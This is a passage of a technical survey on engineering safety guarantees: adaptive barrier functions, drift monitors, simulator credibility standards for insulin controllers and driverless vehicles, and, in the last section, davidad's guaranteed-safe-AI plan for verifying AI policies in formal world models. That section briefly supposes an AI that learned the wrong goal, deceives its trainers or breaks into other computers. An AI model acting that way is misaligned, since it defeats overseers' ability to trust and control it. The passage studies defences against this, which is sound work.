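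In wind tunnel tests with winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the drone had a substantially smaller tracking error than with the best existing nonlinear and adaptive controllers. The method has also been proven exponentially stable, meaning deviations shrink by at least a fixed percentage per unit of time, so bounded disturbances cause only bounded errors.

The remaining error depends on how fast the wind changes. Suppose a controller updates its estimate of a sideways push 50 times a second and corrects 10% of the error each time. After a gust adds 3 m/s², the error falls to about 1 m/s² in 0.2 seconds and 0.2 m/s² in half a second. But if the push keeps growing by 2 m/s² every second, or 0.04 m/s² per update, the estimate always lags by 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 m/s². If the controller responds with 4 m/s² for each metre of offset, the aircraft would then fly 10 cm off its path. Correcting 20% per update would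 halve the offset but let about 45% more sensor noise into the estimate.

A bound on tracking error guarantees that a drone won't hit a wall only if the planned path stays at least that far from the wall. In 2026, *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* combined adaptation with an explicit safety constraint and tested the combination on a simulated drone flying through a narrow gate.

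### Safety limits that change with the estimate

A control barrier function h measures the safety margin and is positive in safe states. Instead of switching to a backup, a filter changes the primary controller's command as little as possible while ensuring that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

The margin h may shrink at a rate of at most αh, so its allowed rate of decrease falls as it gets smaller, and it never reaches zero. Suppose a drone approaches a wall at a commanded speed u while the wind carries it towards the wall at speed w, and h is the distance d to the wall. The condition becomes u + w ≤ αd. If α is 1 per second and w is between −2 and 2 m/s, the commanded speed can be at most 3 m/s when the drone is 5 metres away, because the wind could add another 2 m/s.

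If measurements narrow the wind to between 0.5 and 1 m/s, the limit rises to 4 m/s. But if the wind then jumps to 3 m/s, the filter still accounts for only 1 m/s of wind. Even at the wall, it commands the drone to back away at only 1 m/s, so the wind pushes the drone into the wall at 2 m/s. With the original range, the drone would have hit the wall at 1 m/s.

A guarantee can still hold under slower changes if the engineer knows an upper bound on their rate. If the wind changes by at most 0.2 m/s per second, the filter can widen the range by 0.2 m/s on each side for every second since the last measurement. After three seconds the range is −0.1 to 1.6 m/s, and the limit drops to 3.4 m/s until a new measurement narrows the range. This is the set-membership method from the section on linear plants, with an added allowance for drift. As before, an empty range shows that an assumed limit is false.

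Good control can make drift harder to measure. In the earlier set-membership example, a test at x = 1 left an interval of width 0.2 for the parameter a, but at x = 0.1 the width would be 2. Keeping x near zero therefore gives almost no information about a, even if a is slowly changing.

*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an early work on this idea, left the use of data to reduce the uncertainty for future research. Wang and Xu (2023), in *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, added an algorithm that tightens the parameter bounds. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, defined a barrier function for every possible model and used the one that matches the current estimate. They found that this alone does not guarantee safety, because a new estimate can change the barrier while the drone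 is near it. Adjusting the speed of adaptation restores the guarantee.

Many adaptive proofs track the safety margin minus a penalty for the estimation error:

V = h − (estimation error)² / 2γ,

where γ is the speed of adaptation. The update rule keeps V from falling below zero, so h stays positive even if the estimate never becomes accurate. In the wind example, with an initial error of up to 2 m/s and γ = 1, the drone has to start at least 2 metres from the wall. The argument is usually for parameters that are unknown but constant. If the true wind changes, the estimation error can grow in a way that the update rule doesn't cancel, and V can become negative.

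The 2026 method also includes the estimation error in the quantity tracked in its proof. It keeps the system safe for all bounded parameters and always permits at least the commands a worst-case filter would. In simulations it recovered the performance lost with worst-case filters, but this has not yet been demonstrated on a physical drone.

### A correct average that fails at every gate

Adaptive conformal inference needs no limit on how fast conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put a band around each new prediction, as in the section on taxiing aircraft. They then adjust the band after every step:

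α_next = α_now + γ(α_target − miss).

"Miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the band and 0 otherwise. A lower α_now means a wider band. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_now by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

Once α_now falls to zero or below, the band includes every value and can't miss, and once it reaches 1, the band is empty and must miss. α_now therefore stays between about 0 and 1, so its increases and decreases must nearly cancel. If α_now starts at 0.05, the average miss rate after T steps is within 0.96/(0.01T) of the target in any weather. That is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1 point after 10,000.

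However, the rule controls only the average error rate. Suppose a drone passes a gate at every twentieth step, and the gusts are stronger there than elsewhere. The band is right for 19 steps and misses at the gate. The 19 successes raise α_now by 19 × 0.0005 = 0.0095, and the miss lowers it by the same amount, so the band returns to its old width. The band can therefore miss at every gate while the long-run error rate stays at the 5% target.

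An engineer who expects this can run a separate rule for gates. Its error rate at gates would also approach 5%, but it would learn only from every twentieth step and would still miss at some gates. In a sudden storm, starting from 0.05, the band may miss six times in a row before it widens to include every possible position of the drone. No command is safe for all of those positions, so the controller needs a backup anyway.

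### Drift that outruns the alarm

A monitor protects against drift only if it has time to act:

drift rate × (time to detect + time to recover) < safety margin.

Suppose the cart's brakes deliver 1.0 m/s² when new, and the proof holds as long as they deliver at least 0.8 m/s². The measurement at each stop has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². If any single reading below 0.8 triggers an alarm, new brakes will cause a false alarm about once in 44 stops. If the alarm is triggered only when the average of the last nine stops falls below 0.9, new brakes will set it off only about 0.1% of the time.

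If the brakes lose 0.001 m/s² of deceleration per stop, this alarm typically leaves about a hundred stops for a repair. If a leak suddenly reduces the deceleration to 0.7 m/s², the average takes three or four stops to cross the threshold. But a cart that brakes 3 metres from the wall, with a brake delay of 0.1 seconds, now needs 3.06 metres to stop, so it hits the wall the first time it brakes after the leak. Better statistics can't prevent this collision, because the first measurement of the weakened brakes comes from the stop that fails. The engineer has to include the leak in the uncertainty set or test the brakes while the cart still has room to stop.

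Some monitors compute the reachable set instead of a single path. These monitors account for sudden changes that stay within the assumed limits, but they intervene more often.

### Backups that fail for the same reason

If an engineer designs the monitor and the backup controller with the same wrong friction value, then on an oily floor the monitor switches too late and the backup brakes too weakly. Ariane 501 similarly lost both navigation units because they ran identical software. Auto GCAS relies on the navigation system to determine which way is up, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the danger that a failed navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

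The designers responded by giving "do no harm" priority over preventing collisions. Separate tests check for failed components and implausible data, and the system does not act if they detect any. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected. It also works only for faults the tests can detect, and an error in the terrain map may look entirely plausible.

Several backup controllers can help if they fail under different conditions. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026), a mobile robot switches between backup controllers and computes its safe region for the current conditions during operation. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. A fault not identified at design time could still invalidate all the safe regions at once.

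Some machines have no obvious safe state to return to. A cart can stop and a quadrotor can hover or land, but an aeroplane has to keep moving. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. They also describe a system that proceeds only while it has a complete safe path in reserve. If it can't find a new path, it follows the last one it found. The safety of that path still depends on the model, and another aircraft may have moved into it. Once a collision is unavoidable, the system can only try to minimise the damage.

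### Why false alarms rank above saves

Pilots may stop using an automatic recovery system if it pulls them away from a target for no reason. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Suppose a real threat arises once in 50,000 flight hours and a false alarm once in 1,000. A pilot would then experience about 50 false alarms for every real threat, and might turn the system off long before it was needed.

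*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. For low flying, the pilot can also select a mode with smaller buffers, which give less protection. The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Lift doors, for example, should reopen at the slightest doubt, because a false alarm causes a delay of a few seconds, while a missed obstruction can injure somebody.

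## Simulated patients and virtual road tests accepted as safety evidence

Regulators now accept some simulated tests as evidence when deciding whether to approve a machine for service. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for insulin controllers. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules that include virtual tests for driverless vehicles.

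### What makes a simulator credible

In engineering standards, a simulator is credible if there is enough evidence to trust its results for a particular decision. Verification provides part of that evidence by checking that the program solves its equations correctly. For example, an engineer can halve the time step and see whether the answer changes. The simulated spring in the section on aircraft collision avoidance would fail this check, because its energy loss depends on the time step. Validation compares predictions with measurements of the physical system. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be, given errors in the inputs, parameters and measurements.

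The evidence always applies to a context of use, which states what the simulator will predict, under which conditions, and what role the prediction will play in the decision. A cart simulator validated on dry concrete may be good enough to compare brakes from two suppliers but not to approve the cart for use on damp floors.

V&V 40, a medical device standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018, ties the amount of evidence to "model risk", which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could do. Suppose a simulator misses one dangerous insulin controller in 50, and a nurse at the bedside would catch 95% of the resulting overdoses. An overdose would then harm the patient in one case in 1,000. Without the nurse, the simulator could miss only one dangerous controller in 1,000 to give the same protection, or one in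 10,000 if the harm were also ten times as bad. V&V 40 doesn't require this calculation. Engineers typically rate influence and harm as low, medium or high, and higher ratings call for more rigorous evidence.

### Three hundred simulated patients

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin damages blood vessels over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), which can deprive the brain of fuel within minutes. An artificial pancreas is a closed loop in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller chooses the insulin dose and a pump delivers it.

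The universities of Virginia and Padova built the simulator that the FDA accepted. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The same equations describe every patient, but 26 parameters differ between patients, such as how strongly insulin suppresses the liver's glucose production. The simulator also includes sensor errors and the delay before injected insulin reaches the blood.

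The researchers based the virtual patients on a model fitted to 204 people without diabetes, whose glucose flows they had measured with chemical tracers. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), they assumed that diabetic patients vary in the same way around a different average, with higher glucose production, for instance. They then drew the virtual patients at random from this adjusted distribution. They assumed that children are more sensitive to insulin and adolescents less so.

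Kovatchev and colleagues list three checks of the simulator against real patients. It reproduced the spread of patients' responses to a dose of insulin, the glucose curves of children in a clinical trial, and moderate hypoglycaemia that doctors had induced in adults. They give no figures for how close the curves were, but they do give figures for the sensor. Errors of more than 30 mg/dL made up 2.3% of real sensor errors and 2.8% of simulated ones. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions, but this does not show that they are the same.

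A simulator also allows tests that would be unethical to run on a person. In one, the pump jams and empties its 300-unit reservoir at full speed. A virtual patient who is very sensitive to insulin and starts at 110 mg/dL becomes hypoglycaemic after 37.5 minutes, while one with low sensitivity takes more than two hours. An engineer can use these times to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

In April 2008 the FDA allowed a human trial of a controller solely on the basis of simulated tests. Kovatchev and colleagues stress that the agency had accepted the simulator only for certain preclinical experiments. They say simulation must come before clinical trials but cannot replace them, because a controller that does well in the simulator may still do badly in a patient.

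### How the controllers did in people

The designers of the controller used in the first multinational trial developed it entirely in simulation, in less than six months. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reports on 20 adults who each spent two 22-hour sessions under observation. In one session they chose their own doses under a doctor's supervision, and in the other the controller chose them for 14.5 hours. With the controller, episodes of hypoglycaemia at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night within the target range rose from 64% to 78%. *Closed-loop artificial pancreas using subcutaneous glucose sensing and insulin delivery* (Clarke, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) reports that in Virginia the controller did no better than the patients after breakfast.

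These results support the decision to skip the animal trials. They are weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the trial compared two treatments in people and did not check the simulator's predictions against their results. A controller can also work well despite a poor simulator, because it keeps measuring glucose and can correct for some of the simulator's errors. And 20 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. Even zero severe episodes among them would rule out only rates above 13.9% per patient at 95% confidence.

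### A simulator that missed half the dangerous lows

Visentin's *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (2016) later compared virtual patients directly with real ones. He took 96 glucose curves that doctors had recorded after meals in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. He gave all 100 virtual adults the same meals and insulin, then picked the virtual adult whose curve best fitted each real one. He did this for both the 2008 version of the simulator and a 2013 revision.

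| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of hypoglycaemia | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time in hypoglycaemia | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Hypoglycaemic readings that the simulator matched accurately or with a harmless error | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |

At normal and high glucose levels, both versions matched more than 99% of readings in this sense. The 2008 version, which the FDA had accepted, did worst at low levels, where an insulin controller is most dangerous. It produced too few low-glucose episodes, which makes an aggressive controller look safer than it is.

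The revision did better because it added a mechanism that the first version left out. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it falls too low. As with Schiaparelli's parachute, varying the old parameters could not have produced an effect missing from the equations.

Visentin's test is lenient, since the best of 100 curves may fit partly by luck. The best-fitting virtual adult often differed from the real patient in other ways, such as the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, which differed by 67% on average. Visentin attributes part of this difference to patients whose real dosing was poor. No single virtual adult could match both the dinner and breakfast curves of the same patient. The test therefore supports the claim that the virtual population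 contains curves like the real ones, which is a loose form of the trace conformance used for robot arms. It doesn't show that the simulator can predict a given patient's response.

The breakfast problem arose because a virtual patient's parameters stayed the same all day, while a real patient's insulin sensitivity changes. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted both versions for a single meal only, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic. Yet Kovatchev and colleagues had illustrated the first version by comparing controllers over three days of three meals each. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, added variation within the day and extended the simulator's validity from a single meal to a single day.

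In 2022 the simulator still did not include exercise, which can lower glucose sharply, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Resalat and colleagues had already built a separate simulator that does, described in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (2019).

### V&V 40 applied to an overnight insulin controller

V&V 40 appeared ten years after the FDA's decision, but its steps fit the case well. Suppose a company wants to try a new controller for one night on 20 adults in hospital. The targets below are invented, because the standard leaves them to the engineer.

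1. State the question. Is the controller safe enough for this trial?
2. State the context of use. The simulator will predict how often adults become hypoglycaemic in the seven hours after one dinner, with a particular sensor and pump. There will be no animal tests, but a nurse will measure blood glucose every half hour.
3. Rate the model risk. The simulator's influence is high, because it supplies nearly all the evidence before the trial. The harm from a wrong answer is moderate, because the nurse can give sugar in time.
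4. Set goals for the evidence before seeing the results. Halving the time step must change the lowest glucose value by less than 1 mg/dL, and the simulator must produce at least 80% as many episodes of hypoglycaemia as comparable real patients had.
5. Gather the evidence. By Visentin's count, the 2008 version produces 19 of 37 episodes, or 51%, and the 2013 version 32 of 37, or 86%.
6. Judge whether the evidence is sufficient for this use. The 2013 version meets the second goal and the 2008 version doesn't. The real meals contained about 50 to 70 grams of carbohydrate, and no patient had exercised, so the company should keep to similar dinners and exclude anyone who has been to the gym that day.

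With a goal of 90%, both versions would have failed. The company could then improve the simulator, collect more data, narrow the context of use or reduce the simulator's influence by adding other tests. If the company wanted patients to use the controller at home, an error would do more harm because no nurse would be there, and 86% might no longer be enough.

The choice of measure matters as much as the score, because a simulator could produce exactly 37 episodes on the wrong nights and still score 100%. To help prevent such oversights, V&V 40 lists 13 credibility factors, including software quality, the choice of test samples, and the relevance of the validation tests to the intended use. The engineer has to set a goal for each factor and justify it.

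### Four sets of rules

NASA had earlier written its own standard, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a program to assess the damage from a piece of foam, but the program's test data covered only pieces hundreds of times smaller. The current version of the standard, revision B, dates from 2024. The FDA's 2023 guidance builds on V&V 40, and the European Union has set rules for virtual tests of automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426.

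| Document | Applies to | How it structures the evidence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME V&V 40 | Models used for medical devices | A goal for each of 13 factors, according to model risk | Voluntary |
| FDA guidance of 2023 | Physics-based and mechanistic models in device submissions | V&V 40's approach to risk, with eight categories of evidence | Recommendation |
| NASA-STD-7009B | Models that inform NASA's decisions | Graded levels for factors such as validation and input data | Binding where a NASA programme adopts it |
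| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Virtual tests of automated driving systems | An assessment of the whole set of simulation tools | Law |

In its guidance, the FDA accepts more kinds of evidence than comparisons of one prediction with one measurement. One category compares a virtual population with a clinical one as a whole, without matching individuals, which suits simulators like UVA/Padova. The FDA also encourages companies to discuss their plan with the agency before they gather evidence, so that nobody adjusts the goals to fit the results.

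NASA's standard puts more weight on what decision-makers are told. Engineers must report any assumption or operating limit that a simulation violated, and either give an estimate of its uncertainty or say that they have none. A rule like this would have been useful on Schiaparelli, where nobody followed up a warning from a simulated run.

### Virtual tests in vehicle approval

Road tests alone can't establish the safety of a driverless vehicle before approval. The EU regulation includes a suggested target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this target would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand vehicles running day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours, and a major software update might require repeating the test.

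The regulation therefore lets manufacturers use virtual tests, provided they show that their simulation tools are credible. The approval authority considers five properties:

- capability, or what the tools can simulate and what risks come with using them
- accuracy, or how well they reproduce measured data
- correctness, or how sound the data and algorithms are
- usability, which includes the training of the staff and the management of the process
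- fitness for purpose, or how well the tools suit the roads and conditions where the vehicle will drive.

The manufacturer has to document the tools' assumptions, known limits and sources of uncertainty, and record which software version and data produced each result. It also has to validate both the separate models, such as those of the vehicle and its sensors, and the complete simulation, because errors in the separate models can cancel or add up when they are combined. The regulation sets no general figure for how accurate a simulation must be. The manufacturer proposes the measures and thresholds, and the authority decides whether to accept them.

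The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its rules on 24 June 2026 as two texts. The first is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and it covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These countries have six months to object after they receive formal notice, so the Regulation can't take effect before late December 2026. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries outside that system, such as the United States, can turn into national law.

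According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second text requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to combine virtual, track and road tests. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle can drive safely, and report on the vehicle's performance after deployment. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the test methods, including simulation, must be credible. A separate guidance document, still in draft in May 2026, explains the requirements with examples but adds no obligations.

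Monitoring after deployment is most likely to find a simulator's mistakes, because it covers conditions the manufacturer did not think to simulate. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

### No error bound for untested conditions

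Suppose a driving simulator predicts braking distances to within 5% on dry and wet asphalt, and the manufacturer wants to use it for snow. All four sets of rules require the manufacturer to address the difference. It might argue that the tyre model is based on physics that also holds on snow, or that the vehicle will drive so slowly that a larger error does no harm. A reviewer may or may not accept the argument, but none of the rules contains a formula for calculating a limit on the simulator's error on snow from the 5% on asphalt.

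Such a limit needs a further assumption. Methods in earlier sections assume, for example, that the tested conditions are a random sample of those in use, or that the error changes at a limited rate as conditions change. Engineers can include such a limit in a credibility report, including one derived from paired simulated and physical trials. This evidence is welcome under the standards but generally not required, and most simulators of patients or traffic are too complicated for anyone to justify the assumptions fully.

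A credibility assessment is a structured judgement, and two competent reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same report. It is still valuable. A written context of use would have made Ariane's engineers notice that their software was moving to a rocket with a different trajectory. The assessment of the diabetes simulator was also open to correction, because it stated the limit to single meals, so later researchers knew what to improve.

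### Learned world models

These rules developed around simulators whose equations an engineer can read. A learned world model has no such equations, and its pictures may look right when its physics is wrong. Zhang, Wald and colleagues conclude in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a July 2026 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for assessing a world model for safety-critical use. Older benchmarks such as VBench measure how good a generated video looks. Newer ones such as VideoPhy and WorldModelBench test physical common sense, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can score high despite poor physical reasoning.

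They are especially concerned about using one model both to train a system and to test it. Suppose a world model has learned a friction coefficient of 0.6 for tyres on a wet road, when the true value is 0.4. A car at 20 m/s needs 34 metres to stop in the model and 51 metres on the road. A policy that learns to start braking 40 metres before a stationary car will pass every test in that model and hit the car on a real wet road. A second simulator would expose the error only if its makers had measured the friction independently.

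The same problem can affect a public agency that buys a driverless shuttle. The vendor's simulator is often the most useful because it contains details of the vehicle's sensors and known faults, but the agency may be unable to tell whether the vendor chose favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests. They also propose that the US standards body NIST develop shared evaluation methods. Fei-Fei Li, a co-author, runs World Labs, which sells world models, and the institute has received money from Nvidia and Google. The brief's main finding is unflattering to those companies' products, but its call for public investment in the field would serve their interests.

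Existing standards work addresses part of this problem. The FDA's 2023 guidance excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, but in January 2025 the agency published a draft for drug submissions that applies the same steps to AI models. These steps include defining the question of interest and the context of use, then assessing the model's influence and the harm from a wrong decision. ASME has a subcommittee on verification and validation for machine learning. The UN rules also require vehicle makers who use learned simulators to show that their test methods are credible. These efforts help organise the evidence, but neither the draft nor the UN rules provide a test score that reliably indicates whether a learned model's physics is good enough for a given use. Until such measurements exist, Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators continue to require rigorous field tests.

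## Verifying AI policies inside a formal world model

Field tests are not enough for an AI system whose first failure might be a catastrophe. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, wants a proof that such a system is safe before it acts at all. His 2022 proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, is for people and AI systems to write a formal model of the world together, train a policy inside it, and deploy the policy only if a proof shows that it is safe there. The proof would rule out dangerous behaviour in the model whatever the cause, such as the AI having learned the wrong goal or deceiving its trainers.

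Davidad's Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis links the model to the world. It holds that people can feasibly train a world model that describes enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the period of acute risk from AI. A group of people must also understand the model as fully as scientists understand existing science. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Kolly and Segerie explain that this takes a set of models large enough that reality is not too far from it. This requirement is slightly looser than the containment premise from the first section.

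davidad expects that if one of the plan's hypotheses is false, this will become clear before deployment. That is plausible if nobody manages to build the model, or if nobody can understand it. But a finished model can lack an effect that nobody knows about, like the missing wall in the first section, and still pass every check its builders think of.

### Training against the worst case

In this plan, a verified simulator trains the policy on pessimistic rollouts, simulated runs chosen to show how the current policy could go wrong. Branch and bound finds these runs by splitting the possible conditions into ranges and calculating a worst-case limit for each.

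Suppose a policy will run a country's electricity grid for a day. Evening demand may be anywhere from 30 to 50 gigawatts, and the specification allows a blackout probability of at most 0.5%. The simulator calculates an upper bound of 0.3% for demand below 40 gigawatts, so that range needs no more work. Above 40 gigawatts the bound is 0.8%, which is inconclusive because the true probability may be lower. Splitting this upper range gives bounds of 0.4% below 45 gigawatts and 0.7% above. The simulator then tests 50 gigawatts and finds a probability of 0.6%. This violates the specification, so the case goes back into training.

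Another AI system can suggest which range to split next. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false limit, so nobody has to trust that system. If the model allows a disturbance that pushes in the same direction at every step, the search will find it, unlike the random simulations of Akella and colleagues' mobile robots.

### Two models of a power grid

The world model in davidad's plan is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members. It allows for both uncertainty that people can express as a probability (Bayesian) and uncertainty they can't (Knightian). The hope is that one of the distributions describes reality, even if nobody knows which.

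Suppose the grid's engineers disagree about how households respond to high prices. In model A, households cut their use quickly, and the retrained policy causes a blackout with probability 0.1%. In model B they respond slowly, and the probability is 0.4%. In a mixture that gives model A a weight of q, the probability is

0.1% × q + 0.4% × (1 − q).

This is never more than 0.4%, so the verifier can certify that the policy meets the 0.5% limit by checking only the two original models, without estimating how likely each one is.

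With a stricter limit of 0.2%, the choice of method changes the verdict. An engineer who is 90% sure of model A would calculate an average risk of 0.13% and approve the policy. The policy fails under the credal set, because its risk is twice the limit if model B is right.

The engineers also have to decide whether households can switch between the two kinds of behaviour during the day. Suppose all of model B's risk arises in the morning, when a slow response leaves demand too high. Suppose all of model A's arises in the evening, when everyone switches their heating back on at once. If households are slow in the morning and quick in the evening, the risk is almost 0.5%, higher than under either model alone. A set that allows such switches is safer to rely on, but fewer policies pass.

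If the real grid lies just outside the set of models, the guarantee weakens a little. For example, if some model in the set gives every event a probability within 0.05 percentage points of the true one, the blackout risk is at most 0.45%. But if a faulty update makes a million thermostats switch on together, the true risk could be 3%, even though the certificate would still be correct for the models in the set.

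A commenter on davidad's post explains that the set contains probability distributions rather than every possible event because no useful policy could be safe against everything physics allows. The random motion of molecules, for example, could do almost anything, with a minute probability. Using probabilities excludes such extremely unlikely events, while taking the worst case over the set still covers real disagreements between models.

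### A guarantee relative to the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues generalised this approach in 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI". By their definition, such an AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees, for example by a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
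- The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column below lists what else must be true for a guarantee to hold in the physical world.

| Level | World model | What must also be true |
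|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | There is no formal model from which to transfer a guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions hold in situations unlike its training data |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people wrote | The models it favours include one close to the truth |
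| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts missed nothing important |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The laws apply, and the starting conditions are within the assumed range |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings |

Level 1 includes the learned simulators for which the Stanford brief found no adequate safety benchmark. Engineers can combine levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of a sensor and a weaker model of the people around it. A guarantee that depends on both is no more reliable than the model of the people.

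The first section's two-part risk bound shows how much depends on the model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of catastrophe to one in a billion if the model is valid, and people are 99% sure that it is. Then

P(catastrophe) ≤ 0.000000001 + 0.01, or about 1%.

A proof a thousand times stronger would lower this bound by only one part in ten million, while raising confidence in the model to 99.9% would lower it tenfold. The true risk may be lower, but this argument can't support a one-in-a-billion claim unless confidence in the model is about as high.

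The guarantee also weakens over time, as it did for the cart's repeated stops. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps remains safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the policy makes one decision an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability that it stays safe for a year is only 42%.

One proposal is to deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again before each renewal. In this example, the guarantee is 98% for a single week, but it returns to 42% over 52 weeks unless people improve the model between deployments.

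### Why robots are an easier case

Robotics researchers often measure a model's error on a random sample of situations, but an optimiser selects for errors that make a plan look better, as the planner did with the missing wall. Suppose a policy search compares 1,000 plans for the grid, and the model is accurate for all but one, whose worst side effect it omits. A random choice would pick that plan 0.1% of the time. But the omission inflates the plan's score, and if that makes it the highest, the search picks it every time.

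The same selection undermines the 99% confidence in the example above. The model needs to be valid for the plan the search chooses. If the search tends to select plans that the model gets wrong, confidence in the model for the chosen plan can be much lower than for a typical plan. A credal set helps only if, for every harmful plan the search might find, at least one model in the set predicts the harm.

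Physical trials can't settle the matter either. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out a catastrophe rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a catastrophe, and any trial could cause one. The world also has only one economy and one climate, so nobody can draw independent samples of them. Engineers can test the parts of a system separately, as with the car brake, but they still need to know every way the parts affect each other.

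The plant also includes people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the policy to be safe under every behaviour in the set. Almost no plan that involves people will pass if the set includes everything a person could physically do. Limiting the set to sensible behaviour makes the requirement easier to meet, but the proof then doesn't cover sabotage.

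People may also change their behavior because of the guarantee. Households that trust a certified grid might get rid of their emergency generators, and a blackout would then do more harm than the model predicted. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations and advise designers to assume that conditions will shift.

### Incomplete science and unknown starting conditions

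Critics object that biology and medicine have no complete set of rules from which to prove that something is harmless. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell. They had to choose an unusually simple one, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even perfect laws would not be enough without the system's starting state. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They would infer such facts from data and make the model's uncertainty wide enough to cover what remains unknown.

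To deal with incomplete science, they propose a hierarchy of physical models, an idea that two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had developed earlier. Current physics appears to be accurate outside extreme conditions. A model of a fluid could therefore rest on a model of molecules, and that on a model of atoms, with a proof that each simpler model allows every behavior of the more detailed one. The specification would also forbid the AI from creating conditions in which the physical theories might fail.

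Such proofs could extend a guarantee from detailed physics to simpler models, but scientists rarely have them. They usually fit the simpler model to measurements, because deriving it from the detailed one takes too much computation. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that nobody can simulate even a single room molecule by molecule, but argue that a verified AI would be cautious, so the model can leave out some areas. It wouldn't need advanced particle physics, for example, because the check would reject any plan that might interfere with a particle accelerator.

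A proof also doesn't always require a detailed simulation or an exact starting state. The frictionless spring from the section on aircraft collision avoidance never gains energy, so if x² + v² is at most 1 at the start, x stays between −1 and 1 forever. The engineer needs to know only a limit on the starting energy. This works well for springs and some machines, but nobody knows of a comparable conserved quantity for a brain or a society.

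Conservative over-approximation can also cover some unknowns. Suppose an AI must never break into other computers. A model cannot list every undiscovered software flaw, but it can treat any unusual message as a possible exploit. The AI is then allowed to send only messages from a short approved list. This makes the guarantee more credible but prevents the AI from doing much useful work.

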